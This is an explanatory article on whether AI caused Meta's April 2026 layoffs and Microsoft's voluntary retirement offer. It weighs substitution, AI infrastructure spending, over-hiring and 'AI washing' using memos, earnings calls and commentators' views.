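# Skepticism that AI caused the April 2026 Meta and Microsoft job cuts

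## What Meta and Microsoft announced, and what "caused by AI" can mean

On April 23, 2026, Meta told its employees that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff. The same day, Microsoft told its employees that it was offering voluntary retirement to about 8,750 of them in the United States. Both companies were spending heavily on AI data centers, and much of the press coverage linked the cuts to AI.

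Skeptics answered that AI was not the real cause. Some said that companies had hired more people than later demand justified, especially from 2020 to 2022, and were now using AI as an excuse. Others said that money was moving from staff to data centers, which is different from software taking over people's work. Others disagreed with both explanations and held that Meta, at least, planned to replace work with AI. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words, since people may mean different things when they say that AI "caused" a layoff.

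### Meta's memo

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, announced the layoffs in a memo to staff, which Business Today's *Letting go of meaningful contributors* (2026) printed in full. She wrote that Meta would lay off around 10% of the company on May 20 and close about 6,000 open roles. She said she would normally have settled more of the details first, but the news had leaked. *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo, and that Meta had intended to fill the 6,000 roles.

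Gale gave a percentage but no headcount. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, so a tenth is a little under 7,900, which reporters rounded up to 8,000. Meta (2026) later used the rounded figure in its second-quarter results, reporting that the May reduction affected approximately 8,000 employees and that severance cost $1.18 billion, or nearly $150,000 a person. In the United States, the package included 16 weeks of base pay, two more weeks for each year of employment, and 18 months of health coverage.

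Gale explained the layoffs in one sentence of the memo, writing that they were part of an effort "to run the company more efficiently" and would "allow us to offset the other investments we're making." She added that this was "not an easy tradeoff." She did not mention AI or automation, or say which investments she meant.

Wagner and Ford (2026), in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, took the phrase to allude to AI spending. That is a reasonable reading because, as Ruwitch noted, Meta had forecast in January capital expenditures of up to $135 billion for 2026, almost double the previous year's. O'Brien and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce*, pointed out that Meta also expected its total expenses to rise to between $162 billion and $169 billion, partly because of pay for the AI experts it was recruiting. If the investments included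 that pay as well as buildings and chips, Meta was laying off some employees partly so that it could afford to hire others.

We can infer little from Gale's not mentioning automation, because she was writing in a hurry to people who might be about to lose their jobs, and she left out much else. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reported that, according to a later memo, layoffs and internal transfers would together affect about 20% of the workforce. The article described the changes as part of an overhaul meant to put AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, at the center of Meta's products and internal work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already given his own explanation on April 30.

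### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft announced its voluntary retirement program earlier the same day, in a memo from Amy Coleman, its chief people officer. Eadicicco reported in *Microsoft to offer voluntary retirement to thousands of US employees* that the company had confirmed the program was a one-time offer and the first of its kind at Microsoft. With some exceptions, employees qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70, and they could decline the offer.

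The figure of 8,750 is an estimate. Wagner and Ford got the share, about 7% of Microsoft's US workforce, from an unnamed person familiar with the planning and applied it to the 125,000 US employees the company had in June 2025. O'Brien and Ortutay gave the same figure, citing two unnamed people. It may well be off by several hundred in either direction.

Coleman's stated reasons were vaguer than those of Gale, who at least told employees that Meta was cutting staff to offset something. In the passages that Wagner and Ford quoted, Coleman praised employees' urgency and said that sustaining the pace meant trusting managers and "simplifying to support everyone." The journalists O'Brien and Ortutay made the connection to AI budgets, plausibly inferring that the savings were "likely tied" to the industry's huge spending on AI.

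Two later Microsoft actions are easy to confuse with the April offer. On July 6, the company eliminated about 4,800 roles. In October, it disclosed a much wider buyout offer to 60,000 employees in four countries, according to ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026). Microsoft's statements about these actions don't necessarily apply to the April offer.

### The figure of 23,000

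Many readers met the two announcements as a single number. Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft plan cuts, buyouts that may affect 23,000 jobs* (2026) used it with some care, writing that the plans "could affect as many as 23,000 jobs." The total has three parts:

| Part | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta layoffs | about 8,000 | Employees who lose their jobs |
| Meta open roles | about 6,000 | Vacancies that Meta no longer intends to fill |
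| Microsoft offer | about 8,750 | Employees who may choose to leave |
| Sum | about 22,750 | |

The caution did not last long. The Next Web reported in *Meta is firing 8,000 people. Microsoft is paying 8,750 to leave* (2026) that "up to 23,000 positions will be eliminated or never filled," but ended the article by giving the figure without "up to." The total would be that high only if every eligible Microsoft employee accepted the offer and Microsoft left all their posts empty.

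Most of the eligible Microsoft employees stayed. Coleman wrote in her July 6 message, *The latest in our company transformation*, that "more than 30%" of them took the offer. If about 8,750 were eligible, that is somewhat more than 2,600 people. Adding Meta's 8,000 gives about 10,600 departures, less than half of the headline number. The 6,000 vacancies Meta closed are a loss to whoever would have filled them, and they belong in any account of how large Meta had planned to become. But nobody lost a salary when Meta closed them, because nobody was working in those jobs.

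Adding the two companies' numbers together is also misleading because it suggests one event with one cause. Evidence about why Meta dismissed people does little to explain why Microsoft invited some of its longer-serving staff to retire.

### Four claims about AI and a job cut

People who say AI caused a layoff usually mean one of the first three claims below, and skeptics often reply with the fourth.

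Substitution means AI already does the work of the people the company lets go. For example, an insurer might dismiss 40 of its 50 claims handlers once its software handles nine claims in ten without help. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, came close to claiming substitution in a note to investors on the day of Meta's announcement. O'Brien and Ortutay quoted him describing a strategy of using AI tools to "automate tasks that once required large teams." Ives was interpreting Meta's strategy from outside, and in the quoted passage he identified no team whose tasks AI had taken over.

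Under expected substitution, a company cuts jobs because it believes that AI will soon do the work. Suppose that the same insurer dismisses the 40 handlers in January because a supplier has promised the software for June. The remaining ten struggle to handle the work until then. If the software works poorly, the insurer may have to hire again, but its belief in the software was still the reason for the dismissals.

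In a spending trade-off, a company cuts staff costs because it is spending more on AI infrastructure, whether or not AI does anyone's job. For example, a video-streaming company might commit $2 billion to a data center while its board insists on holding down total costs, so it closes its events team and cuts some of its recruiters. It then holds fewer events rather than using software to organize them. The same people might have lost their jobs if the company had spent the $2 billion on a film studio instead.

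The fourth claim is that AI is only an excuse. This is commonly called AI washing, which here means blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway. For example, a retailer might hire 300 people to handle a boom in online orders, then let 200 of them go after the boom ends. In its press release, the retailer describes an "AI-first future" because that sounds better to investors than admitting that managers misjudged demand. The actual reason is right-sizing, which means cutting a workforce that management thinks is larger than the business needs.

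Definitions of AI washing vary. The Next Web applied the term to a company that cites its AI strategy alongside layoffs and lets investors infer that machines are replacing people, even though it has no AI system capable of doing so. That definition would cover the streaming company if it promoted its AI strategy while closing the events team. The narrower definition used here would not, because the events team would still have its jobs without the data center. The narrower definition also requires that someone blamed AI for the cuts. Gale's memo did not, so anyone alleging AI washing would have to point to other statements by Meta or accuse the analysts and reporters who supplied the AI explanation.

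These claims are easy to confuse, even within one article. The Next Web's headline said that both companies were spending the savings on AI, which describes a spending trade-off. The article itself said that the cuts "are not funding the AI buildout" but were a signal that management saw the current workforce as obsolete, "whether or not the technology has made it obsolete in practice." That is much closer to expected substitution. The Next Web also asked whether AI was doing the work of the people leaving or the companies were only converting payroll into capital expenditure.

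### Would the cut have happened without AI?

A standard way to test a causal claim is to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. If the layoff would not have happened without AI, AI was a cause of it. If it would have happened anyway, AI was not a cause, or at least the layoff did not depend on it.

"Without AI" could mean without the AI tools the company now uses, without the belief that such tools will soon do more, or without the spending on data centers. The table below removes one of these at a time and keeps everything else the same.

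| If the true explanation is | Without today's AI tools | Without the belief that AI will soon do the work | Without the AI infrastructure spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | No cut | Cut | Cut |
| Expected substitution | Cut | No cut | Cut |
| Spending trade-off | Cut | Cut | No cut |
| AI washing | Cut | Cut | Cut |

The streaming company would still cut its events team if it had no AI tools in its offices, so in that sense AI did not take the jobs. But it would keep the team if it canceled the data center, so in another sense AI caused the cuts. Much of the argument over Meta is similar. A skeptic who says that no machine is doing the work of the 8,000 and a critic who says that they lost their jobs because of the AI race can both be right.

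A real job cut may not fit neatly into one category in the table. AI tools that work well today strengthen the belief that better ones are coming, and that belief is one reason companies build data centers. AI can also affect the size or timing of a cut. If a company would have dismissed 4% of its staff anyway but dismisses 10% because of its data centers, AI spending accounts for six of the ten percentage points.

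Failing the test doesn't always rule out AI as a cause, either. Suppose a company is overstaffed and also short of cash for AI data centers, and either problem would have been enough to cause the same layoffs. If one problem were removed, the other would still cause the layoffs, so the test, applied to each separately, would count neither as a cause. That can't be a complete explanation of the layoffs. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a real possibility at any company that has both over-hired and spent on AI.

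In Microsoft's program, the company decided to make the offer and each employee decided whether to accept it. AI might explain the company's decision and have nothing to do with the employees' decisions. Some who accepted would presumably have retired within a year or two anyway.

### Salaries, data centers and the books

Whether a company needs to "offset" its investments depends partly on how accountants treat them. A salary is an operating expense, which the company charges against profit in the period when the employee does the work. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The company pays for these at or near the time of purchase but spreads the charge against profit, called depreciation, over the years it expects to use them. If a company pays $5 billion for servers and expects them to last five years, its cash falls by $5 billion at once and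 its profit by about $1 billion a year.

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending was $31.08 billion, far more than its $6.36 billion charge for depreciation and amortization (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents). Much of that charge was for things bought in earlier years. Operations brought in $31.86 billion in cash, which left $784 million after capital spending, an amount known as free cash flow. In the third quarter, capital spending rose to $34.91 billion and free cash flow fell to minus $2.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

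A company in this position can report large profits but have almost no cash left over and most of the depreciation on its new data centers still to come. Cutting jobs helps with both problems, but only after the company has paid severance. The pay of a newly hired AI researcher is also an operating expense, though managers tend to call it an investment. Gale's phrase about offsetting "other investments" could therefore refer to this year's cash, to the depreciation that will reduce later profits, or to the salaries of the people Meta was hiring as it let others go.

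## The view that AI is an excuse for ordinary right-sizing

The simplest skeptical explanation of the cuts doesn't involve data centers at all. Its supporters think that technology companies employed too many people and that AI gave them a respectable reason for letting some go. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Companies hired more people than they turned out to need, especially during the pandemic.
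2. Admitting this is embarrassing, because the executives announcing the layoffs are often the ones who approved the hiring.
3. AI offers a more flattering reason, since it makes a shrinking company look modern and investors like it.
4. AI is not yet reliable enough to have taken over the work of the people who left.
5. So the layoffs would have happened anyway, and AI is only an excuse for them.

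Martha Gimbel, executive director of the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, described the motive for using AI as an excuse in a February interview with Fortune (2026). She said that no chief executive is going to announce "I'm a really bad CEO" and then ask shareholders for their continued trust, and that it is easier to say the world is changing quickly and the company will "rightsize" and invest.

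The argument is weak where it concludes from AI's unreliability that the cuts were ordinary right-sizing. If AI can't yet do the work, it can't have replaced the workers, but a company might still cut jobs because it expects AI to improve or needs money for data centers. A skeptic would have to rule out those reasons, or show that over-hiring alone would have led to layoffs of about this size in spring 2026. Few people who made the argument tried to do either, mostly because they were talking about layoffs in general.

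### How layoffs came to be called AI washing

The phrase "AI washing" is modeled on "greenwashing," the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a business is. In its wider sense, it means exaggerating AI's role in a business, whether or not layoffs are involved. Fortune applied it to a 600% surge in the shares of Allbirds, a shoe company, in a May 21, 2026, headline in its *Layoffs* section.

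Writers on AI washing in layoffs often cite Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He was not the first to apply the phrase to job cuts, since Fortune had done so on February 2 in the article with Gimbel's comments. Altman spoke later that month at a summit in India. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he told CNBC-TV18 that some people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do," which matches the narrow definition of AI washing used here.

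Altman's remarks give the full argument little support, though. In the same sentence, he said there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs" and that he didn't know the percentages. He expected the effect on jobs to become "palpable" within a few years. He was talking about companies in general, two months before Meta and Microsoft announced their cuts.

### Skeptics who spoke before April 23

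Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went much further than Altman. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) reported on March 31 that he had said on the podcast 20VC that every large company was overstaffed by at least 25%, most by 50% and many by 75%. He said they now had "the silver bullet excuse: Ah, it's AI," and that until December, AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting.

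Andreessen's percentages are round guesses. His lowest figure, 25% overstaffing, means a company has 125 employees for every 100 it needs and would have to cut a fifth of its staff to reach the right size. Meta cut a tenth, so even by that estimate it would still have had far too many people after its layoffs. A surplus that large and that common could explain almost any layoff in almost any year, so it does little to explain why Meta acted when it did.

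Nikkei Asia reported that employers attributed almost half of the technology layoffs in early 2026 to AI and automation. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told Nikkei he didn't know whether the cuts were related to actual productivity gains, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter*. He said AI sometimes becomes "the scapegoat from a financial perspective," for example when a company has hired too many people. He thought companies would need another six months to a year to see real gains, and that layoffs driven by AI could still come.

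Jason Droege, then the interim chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, spoke at a conference in Washington on April 16. Semafor's *Scale's CEO says AI-related layoffs are often theater* (2026) reported that he said firms were "washing the layoffs," using AI to explain what he called ordinary "right-sizing." He also said that AI was still too unreliable for some important decisions. It might make a financial mistake that cost someone an extra $200,000 a year in taxes, he said, and that a human adviser would easily spot. Scale steered its customers away from problems that AI couldn't yet solve safely.

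Droege had been saying something similar for months. In September 2025, he called it "preposterous" for business leaders to think they could install a model, get fast results and start cutting jobs, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*.

Droege spoke a week before the two announcements, so he was describing a pattern rather than these cuts. Semafor did not quote him naming any company, and neither did Benzinga's *Employment 'Apocalypse' Fears Are Overblown, Scale AI CEO Says*, which relied on Semafor's account. Some readers may have thought he did, because Ground News' *Employment 'Apocalypse' Fears Are Overblown, Scale AI CEO Says* listed Benzinga's story with Meta and Oracle in the title. He could have had Meta in mind, since the press had reported for weeks that it was planning large layoffs, but none of his known remarks show this.

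At the same conference, US senator Mark Warner said that chief executives were publicly downplaying the scale of the job cuts they were considering, according to Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026). If he was right, executives may hide AI's effect on jobs as well as exaggerate it.

### Skeptics who spoke about Meta or Microsoft

The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (April 29, 2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, describes three ways of looking at the layoffs, depending on whether one thinks AI is an emerging superintelligence, mostly hype or a useful tool. On the "mostly hype" reading, companies that hired aggressively during the pandemic and now face financial pressure blame AI because it is the more palatable explanation.

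Riemer and Peter's example was Meta, which had said in March that it would close its virtual-reality platform Horizon Worlds. Reality Labs, the division responsible for the platform, employed 15,000 people in January. Riemer and Peter wrote that Meta "may just be repackaging earlier failures as AI-driven productivity gains," but also that nobody outside the company knew in detail whose jobs it was cutting. They gave no comparable example for Microsoft.

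Riemer and Peter thought that a different explanation, the "useful tool" view, had the most merit. On that view, executives believe that AI will change how people build software but don't know how, so they cut staff, expect the same output and leave the remaining teams to work out how to use AI to produce it. If so, AI was a real reason for the cuts even though it had not taken over anyone's job. Riemer and Peter proposed testing this by watching whom the companies hired next. If the companies only kept the savings, "the cynics were right." If they hired people with different skills and became more capable, that would support the "useful tool" view.

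In HRD's *In the new layoff era, AI is the 'scapegoat'*, the HR consultant Steve Boese commented on Meta's plans and called AI "a convenient scapegoat," though he introduced this as "the cynical answer." He also said most companies were guessing at their productivity gains. In the same article, the economist Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, disagreed about the cause. He thought some companies were letting people go because they expected not to need them in a few months or a year. In his view, technological progress increasingly explained why some industries were cutting staff as their profits grew, and pandemic over-hiring explained less of it.

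Umar Ruhi, a professor of digital transformation at the University of Ottawa, took a middle position. Logothetis quoted him in *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI* describing Meta's layoffs as a mix of "genuine AI-driven restructuring" and AI washing. Ruhi listed recruiting, sales, content operations and middle management among the roles Meta was cutting, and said AI tends to replace human work in such roles. This is some evidence that AI contributed to the cuts, but it is weak because companies often cut recruiters when they stop hiring, and Meta had just closed 6,000 vacancies.

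Around the time of the layoffs on May 20, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, said that AI could give chief executives a shareholder-friendly excuse for layoffs that had other causes, including over-hiring (*It might feel like layoffs are soaring. They're not*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, first published by the Washington Post). He inferred that the practice was common because there is a word for it, which shows at least that people often suspect it.

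On May 30, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) accused Mark Zuckerberg of using AI as an excuse. It suggested that two other expenses had done more to force the cuts: about $80 billion spent on the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality project, and pay packages for AI researchers that reached $300 million or more. Only the metaverse spending fits the right-sizing argument well, because if the researchers' pay strained the budget, Meta's pursuit of AI did help cause the layoffs.

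In June, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Is AI replacing tech workers or providing an excuse for job cuts?* (2026), quoted two more skeptics. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, said of technology companies generally that making way for AI was "a nice excuse" and that some of those cutting jobs "may have overhired" or might be losing market share. Ava Sazanami, who worked at Meta from 2022 to 2025, pointed to the industry's record profits and said AI was "an excuse to some extent." High profits suggest that Meta could have afforded to keep the 8,000 workers, but they don't show that it had too many. Sazanami had also left the company before it planned these layoffs.

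It is less clear whether Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, holds this view. His slides from May, *Why are there so many layoffs at public companies* (Cappelli, 2026), list the reasons companies have given over time: pandemic over-hiring in 2025, then in 2026 that AI was cutting jobs, that AI would cut jobs, and finally that companies needed the savings to pay for AI. He saw no evidence for any of the three AI explanations. When the stated reason changes every few months and the layoffs continue, it is fair to suspect another cause. But his list also includes over-hiring, as the previous year's fashionable explanation. That explanation is also convenient for management, since it presents a layoff as the correction of an old mistake.

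Two other well-known commentators make different arguments, although articles about layoffs sometimes group them with the skeptics. *The AI layoff panic Is built on a false premise* (Workman, 2026) names both companies but argues that Microsoft was choosing to spend on AI infrastructure over headcount. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May that companies replacing engineers with AI showed "a lack of imagination," as PC Gamer reported. His criticism assumes that some companies really are cutting jobs because of AI. In June he offered a different explanation, that companies cut jobs because they see others doing so, according to IBTimes UK's *Think AI Is Taking Your Job?*.

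### What the speakers had to gain

Several of these people had a commercial interest in the question. Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion in June 2025 and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. It's hard to say which way these ties would have pushed Droege. Meta's managers are unlikely to have welcomed his calling layoffs theater a week before they announced their own.

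Droege's own experience with right-sizing may have mattered more. In July 2025, a month after the Meta deal, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff. Droege told employees that the data-labeling business had brought in too many people too quickly, according to OODAloop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. But that layoff may have had other causes too, because Scale had reportedly been losing customers since the deal (Jackson, 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*).

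Droege's note also counts against the idea that over-hiring is too embarrassing to admit. He had been in charge for only a few weeks, so admitting it was easier for him than for most executives. But Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, acknowledged that Block had grown too much during the pandemic while also citing AI for its layoffs. Zuckerberg wrote "I got this wrong" in his message to employees about the November 2022 job cuts. Saying so again four years later may be more embarrassing, but an executive who has already admitted over-hiring in public has less need of an excuse.

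People who sell AI have a more general interest in AI not being blamed for lost jobs. Semafor reported in May that audiences were booing graduation speakers who mentioned AI, and that AI-linked layoffs were becoming a political issue before the midterm elections. Altman and Droege sold AI products. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and he joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008.

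AI companies can gain from claims that AI will replace workers, because customers will pay more for software that can do so. Hassabis suspected that some predictions of mass job losses had "an ulterior motive," such as raising money, according to CXM's *The AI Job Displacement Narrative Is Shifting. Employee Anxiety Isn't*.

Hodjat's position shows how one company can have both interests. Cognizant earns money by helping clients use AI, and in February he told Reuters that clients still needed that help (*Threat to large IT firms 'overblown', Cognizant's AI chief says*, 2026). He told Nikkei that Cognizant did not expect to lay off staff. CRN's *Cognizant Sets Aside $270 Million For Layoffs* reported that in late April the company announced a restructuring to make its operations AI-enabled, and planned to spend more than $270 million on severance and related costs. Cognizant said it would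 also hire more graduates. The restructuring soon contradicted Hodjat's statement about his own company, but it does not make him wrong about others.

### Whether AI was good enough by April 2026

Some of the skeptics' remarks about AI's abilities cast much more doubt on its role in earlier layoffs than in Meta's. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "lazy" to blame AI for job losses. According to Open Magazine's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Slams 'Lazy' AI Job Loss Narrative*, he asked how companies could have been laying people off because of AI years ago if it had become useful "only six months ago." Shibu (2026), in *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs*, reported the interview on May 27, so Huang was dating useful AI to about November 2025. Andreessen dated it to December, more than four months before Meta announced its layoffs. By either date, AI could have been good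 enough to play some part in them.

Hodjat's estimate does cover April, since he thought real productivity gains were still at least six months away. Droege's point about reliability covers it too, but mistakes in financial decisions matter only for some jobs. A company can also reduce its staff even if no AI system can do any one person's whole job. Riemer and Peter mentioned a claim by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI had made the company's engineering 10% faster. If 100 engineers can do what used to take 110, a company with a fixed amount of work needs only about 91 of them, a cut of 9%, which is close to Meta's 10%.

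The amount of work is rarely fixed. Andreessen argued that when programmers become more productive, companies give them more to do. Pichai was also describing Google's engineers, and Meta laid off many other kinds of staff. The calculation shows only that an unreliable tool could still account for a cut of this size. Whether it did so at Meta depends on what Meta's managers believed and planned.

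### Whether there was a false claim to expose

Neither company told its staff that AI had replaced them, though calling AI an excuse implies that someone gave it as the reason. Gale wrote about efficiency and offsetting investments, and Coleman wrote about simplifying. Riemer and Peter described all the companies they discussed as "evoking AI without outright blaming it."

Other executives were less cautious. When Cloudflare, an internet services company, laid off 1,100 people in May, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told employees that this was "not a cost-cutting exercise" and that the company was restructuring for "the agentic AI era." A skeptic could try to prove him wrong by showing that Cloudflare was only cutting costs. Gale's memo contains no similar claim. Proof that Meta was overstaffed would not contradict her, because running a company "more efficiently" is a polite way of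 describing right-sizing.

The skeptics' best reply is that Meta didn't have to blame AI for the layoffs, because others did so on its behalf. A Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer stated that Meta had attributed the layoffs partly to the effects of AI, but later gave a different account, in which Meta had effectively said that its AI spending required cuts elsewhere. The New York Times wrote that Meta had "partly blamed" AI. The Miami Herald published an article that treated Meta's tracking of employees' computer tasks as an admission that it was training their AI replacements.

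Zuckerberg encouraged the view that AI explained the cuts. He told investors on an April call that one or two people were now building in a week what would previously have taken dozens of people months. Meta then did not correct that impression. It did not respond to the Washington Post's request for comment, and it told the New York Times only that the changes varied by team. Its shares rose on the day the layoffs began, according to Semafor.

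This reply has some force, but it supports a lesser charge than AI washing. It shows that Meta benefited from an impression it had helped to create, but not that the impression was false. The benefit is also hard to attribute to AI, since Semafor noted that Meta's shares had risen virtually every time it announced job cuts. If investors reward Meta for any cut in costs, it would have gained much the same by saying that it had too many people.

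Zuckerberg may also have believed what he told investors. According to a later Reuters investigation, summarized by Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, Meta's leaders had decided to shrink teams by 60% because of AI before Zuckerberg changed his mind. Such an internal plan is difficult to explain if AI was only a public excuse.

The reply is weaker still for Microsoft. *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'* (Betz, 2026) reports that when the company cut about 4,800 jobs in July, it said AI was changing work but not replacing the affected employees. That statement was about a different action from the April offer, and public anger may have made AI a less attractive excuse by July. Even so, Microsoft could have used AI as a flattering explanation and rejected it. The company may well have offered retirement in April because it had more staff than it wanted, but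 a skeptic would need a statement in which it blamed AI to call the offer AI washing.

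## The view that AI spending, not AI labor, drove the cuts

Other skeptics largely accepted the explanation in Gale's memo. They agreed that AI had something to do with the cuts, but only because of what it cost. In their view, the companies moved money from payroll to data centers, and no software took over the work of the people who left.

Quartz's *AI isn't replacing workers* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Technology companies have committed to buying huge numbers of chips and buildings. They cut payroll, one of the largest costs managers can still control, to protect their financial results while they build. Quartz cited Daniel Keum, a professor at Columbia Business School, who said some workers were losing their jobs because companies were moving resources toward AI and away from everything else, not because anyone had automated their roles. Keum was describing a general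 pattern, since Columbia Business School's *AI Investment Is Driving Job Losses Through Budget Reallocation* (2026) is dated April 18, five days before Meta and Microsoft announced their cuts.

The argument predates the April 2026 cuts. When the network equipment maker Cisco laid off 7% of its workforce in 2024, its chief executive said it was shifting "hundreds of millions of dollars" into AI and other growing parts of the business. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Deedy Das of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures had also attributed that year's technology layoffs to AI spending. Microsoft had just laid off about 15,000 people in two rounds, in a year when it planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure.

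### What Zuckerberg told employees

The best evidence for this view at Meta comes from Zuckerberg's remarks about the layoffs at a company town hall on April 30, which Reuters heard. Reuters had revealed the layoff plan in March, but its reporter Katie Paul wrote that Zuckerberg had not addressed employees directly about the layoffs until the town hall.

Zuckerberg said Meta's "two major cost centers" were "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things." Compute is processing power, which for Meta mostly means chips and the data centers that house them. He said that investing more in one left less capital for the other, so Meta needed to "take down the size of the company somewhat."

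He also said that getting employees to use AI tools and work more efficiently "is not the thing that's driving layoffs." According to Paul, he said the cuts were also unrelated to Meta's reorganization of teams around an "AI native" structure and to its efforts to build agents that could do work tasks on their own. But he hedged the denial about AI tools, saying "we'll see how all this stuff trends" and that the company would "be able to share more soon." He declined to rule out further cuts and said he had no "crystal ball plan" for the next three years.

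The denial about AI tools covers only what was driving the layoffs at the time. Meta could still have been cutting jobs because it expected AI to do more of the work later. The denial about the reorganization is broader, but Paul paraphrased it, so it is hard to know how firmly Zuckerberg put it. It also conflicts with internal documents that Reuters described in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). In those documents, the May layoffs were the first wave of Project OT, Meta's "Organization Transformation" plan to rebuild teams around AI agents.

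Some coverage left out the most important part of what Zuckerberg told employees, that Meta was shrinking because of what it was spending on AI. Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg tells Meta employees AI tools are not driving job cuts* (2026) quoted his denial about AI tools and then stated that he "did not identify the real driver," although Paul's report shows that he did. Readers who saw only the denial could easily have thought he was saying that AI had nothing to do with the layoffs.

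### Li's answer to investors

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, had discussed the layoffs with investors a day earlier. In her prepared remarks, she said that a "leaner operating model" would let the company move faster and help offset its investments (Meta, *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Gale had given employees almost the same explanation.

Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, then asked how much of the 10% cut was due to efficiencies from AI and how much to "the need to stay fit." Li didn't give a breakdown. She said "we don't really know what the optimal size of the company will be," because AI capabilities were advancing so quickly. She said AI tools were already increasing the output of Meta's engineers, and the company leaned toward using them to build more products than it otherwise would have. She then returned to the cost of infrastructure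 and the need to operate efficiently.

Li's answer fits the spending view less well than her prepared remarks do. If spending alone determined Meta's headcount, the right number would depend on its revenue and the price of data centers, but Li said it also depended on what AI could do. On the other hand, a company that wants to build more products has less reason to lay people off when its engineers become more productive.

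Zuckerberg told investors on the same call that Meta was "streamlining our teams so they aren't bigger than they need to be," which sounds like an ordinary correction for overstaffing. Within two days, he and Li had made statements that could support nearly every explanation for the cuts.

### What Workman argued

In a Fortune commentary published on May 1, Valerie Capers Workman, the chief human resources officer of Empower Pharmacy and a former head of HR at Tesla, rejected the idea that layoffs at Meta and Microsoft show what will happen to everyone else. That idea is the "false premise" to which the headline attributes the "AI layoff panic." She did not deny that AI was linked to the cuts.

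Workman began with the two announcements and both companies' record spending on AI infrastructure. She noted that Meta was also grading employees on their use of AI and recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to train its models. She thought people who saw all this as a preview of every white-collar job were "half right." She expected the monitoring to spread, because any mid-sized company could already license the software.

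Workman did not expect the layoffs to spread in the same way, because she thought hyperscalers were unusual. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would spend about $650 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Microsoft was offering buyouts because it had chosen to speed up AI infrastructure spending "over maintaining headcount." Meta had so many users that automating even one workflow could affect billions of people. Most employers had far smaller budgets and audiences. She therefore expected most professionals to work with AI tools that took over routine research and first drafts, and she advised them to learn the tools and stay calm.

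Workman was more certain than most commentators that AI was behind Microsoft's offer, but she cited no statement by Microsoft and no figures from its accounts that tied the offer to AI spending. O'Brien and Ortutay had only called that connection likely. The Next Web made a similar claim, that the program was designed to achieve the same result as mass layoffs with less damage to Microsoft's reputation. These outsiders' interpretations are much weaker evidence than Zuckerberg's explanation of his own company's layoffs.

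Workman's $650 billion figure for the four hyperscalers is consistent with an estimate Quartz cited from the research firm Futurum Group, which put the total for those companies plus Oracle at $660 billion to $690 billion. She gave Meta 3.5 billion monthly users, but Meta reports about that many daily users, so she understated its reach.

Her figure for the workforce is much further off. Citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, she wrote that more than 80% of US workers are employed at companies that are not hyperscalers. The bureau does not sort employers this way, but the share can be estimated. US employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls. Amazon has around 1.5 million employees worldwide, and the other three hyperscalers have about half a million between them. Even if all of these people worked in the United States, they would make up little more than 1% of the total. "More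 than 80%" is therefore true, but the real share is close to 99%.

The mistake makes little difference to Workman's argument, because the share of people who work elsewhere isn't evidence of whether other employers will behave as Meta and Microsoft did. It only measures how many people will be safe if she is right, or at risk if she is wrong.

Companies that only rent AI tools still have to pay for them, and some may take the money from payroll. Quartz reported some evidence of this. In a March survey of 866 US business leaders by the résumé site ResumeBuilder.com, 54% said their companies had cut or would cut employees' compensation to free up money for AI in 2026. The survey was about compensation, not layoffs, and a résumé site is not the most reliable source on the subject.

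### Whether AI spending counts as an AI cause

AI could have caused the layoffs even if it isn't replacing workers. In the *Challenger Report* (2026) for April, Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts announced job cuts, said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles." If Meta would have kept the 8,000 employees had it not been building AI data centers, it is strange to say that AI did not cause their layoffs.

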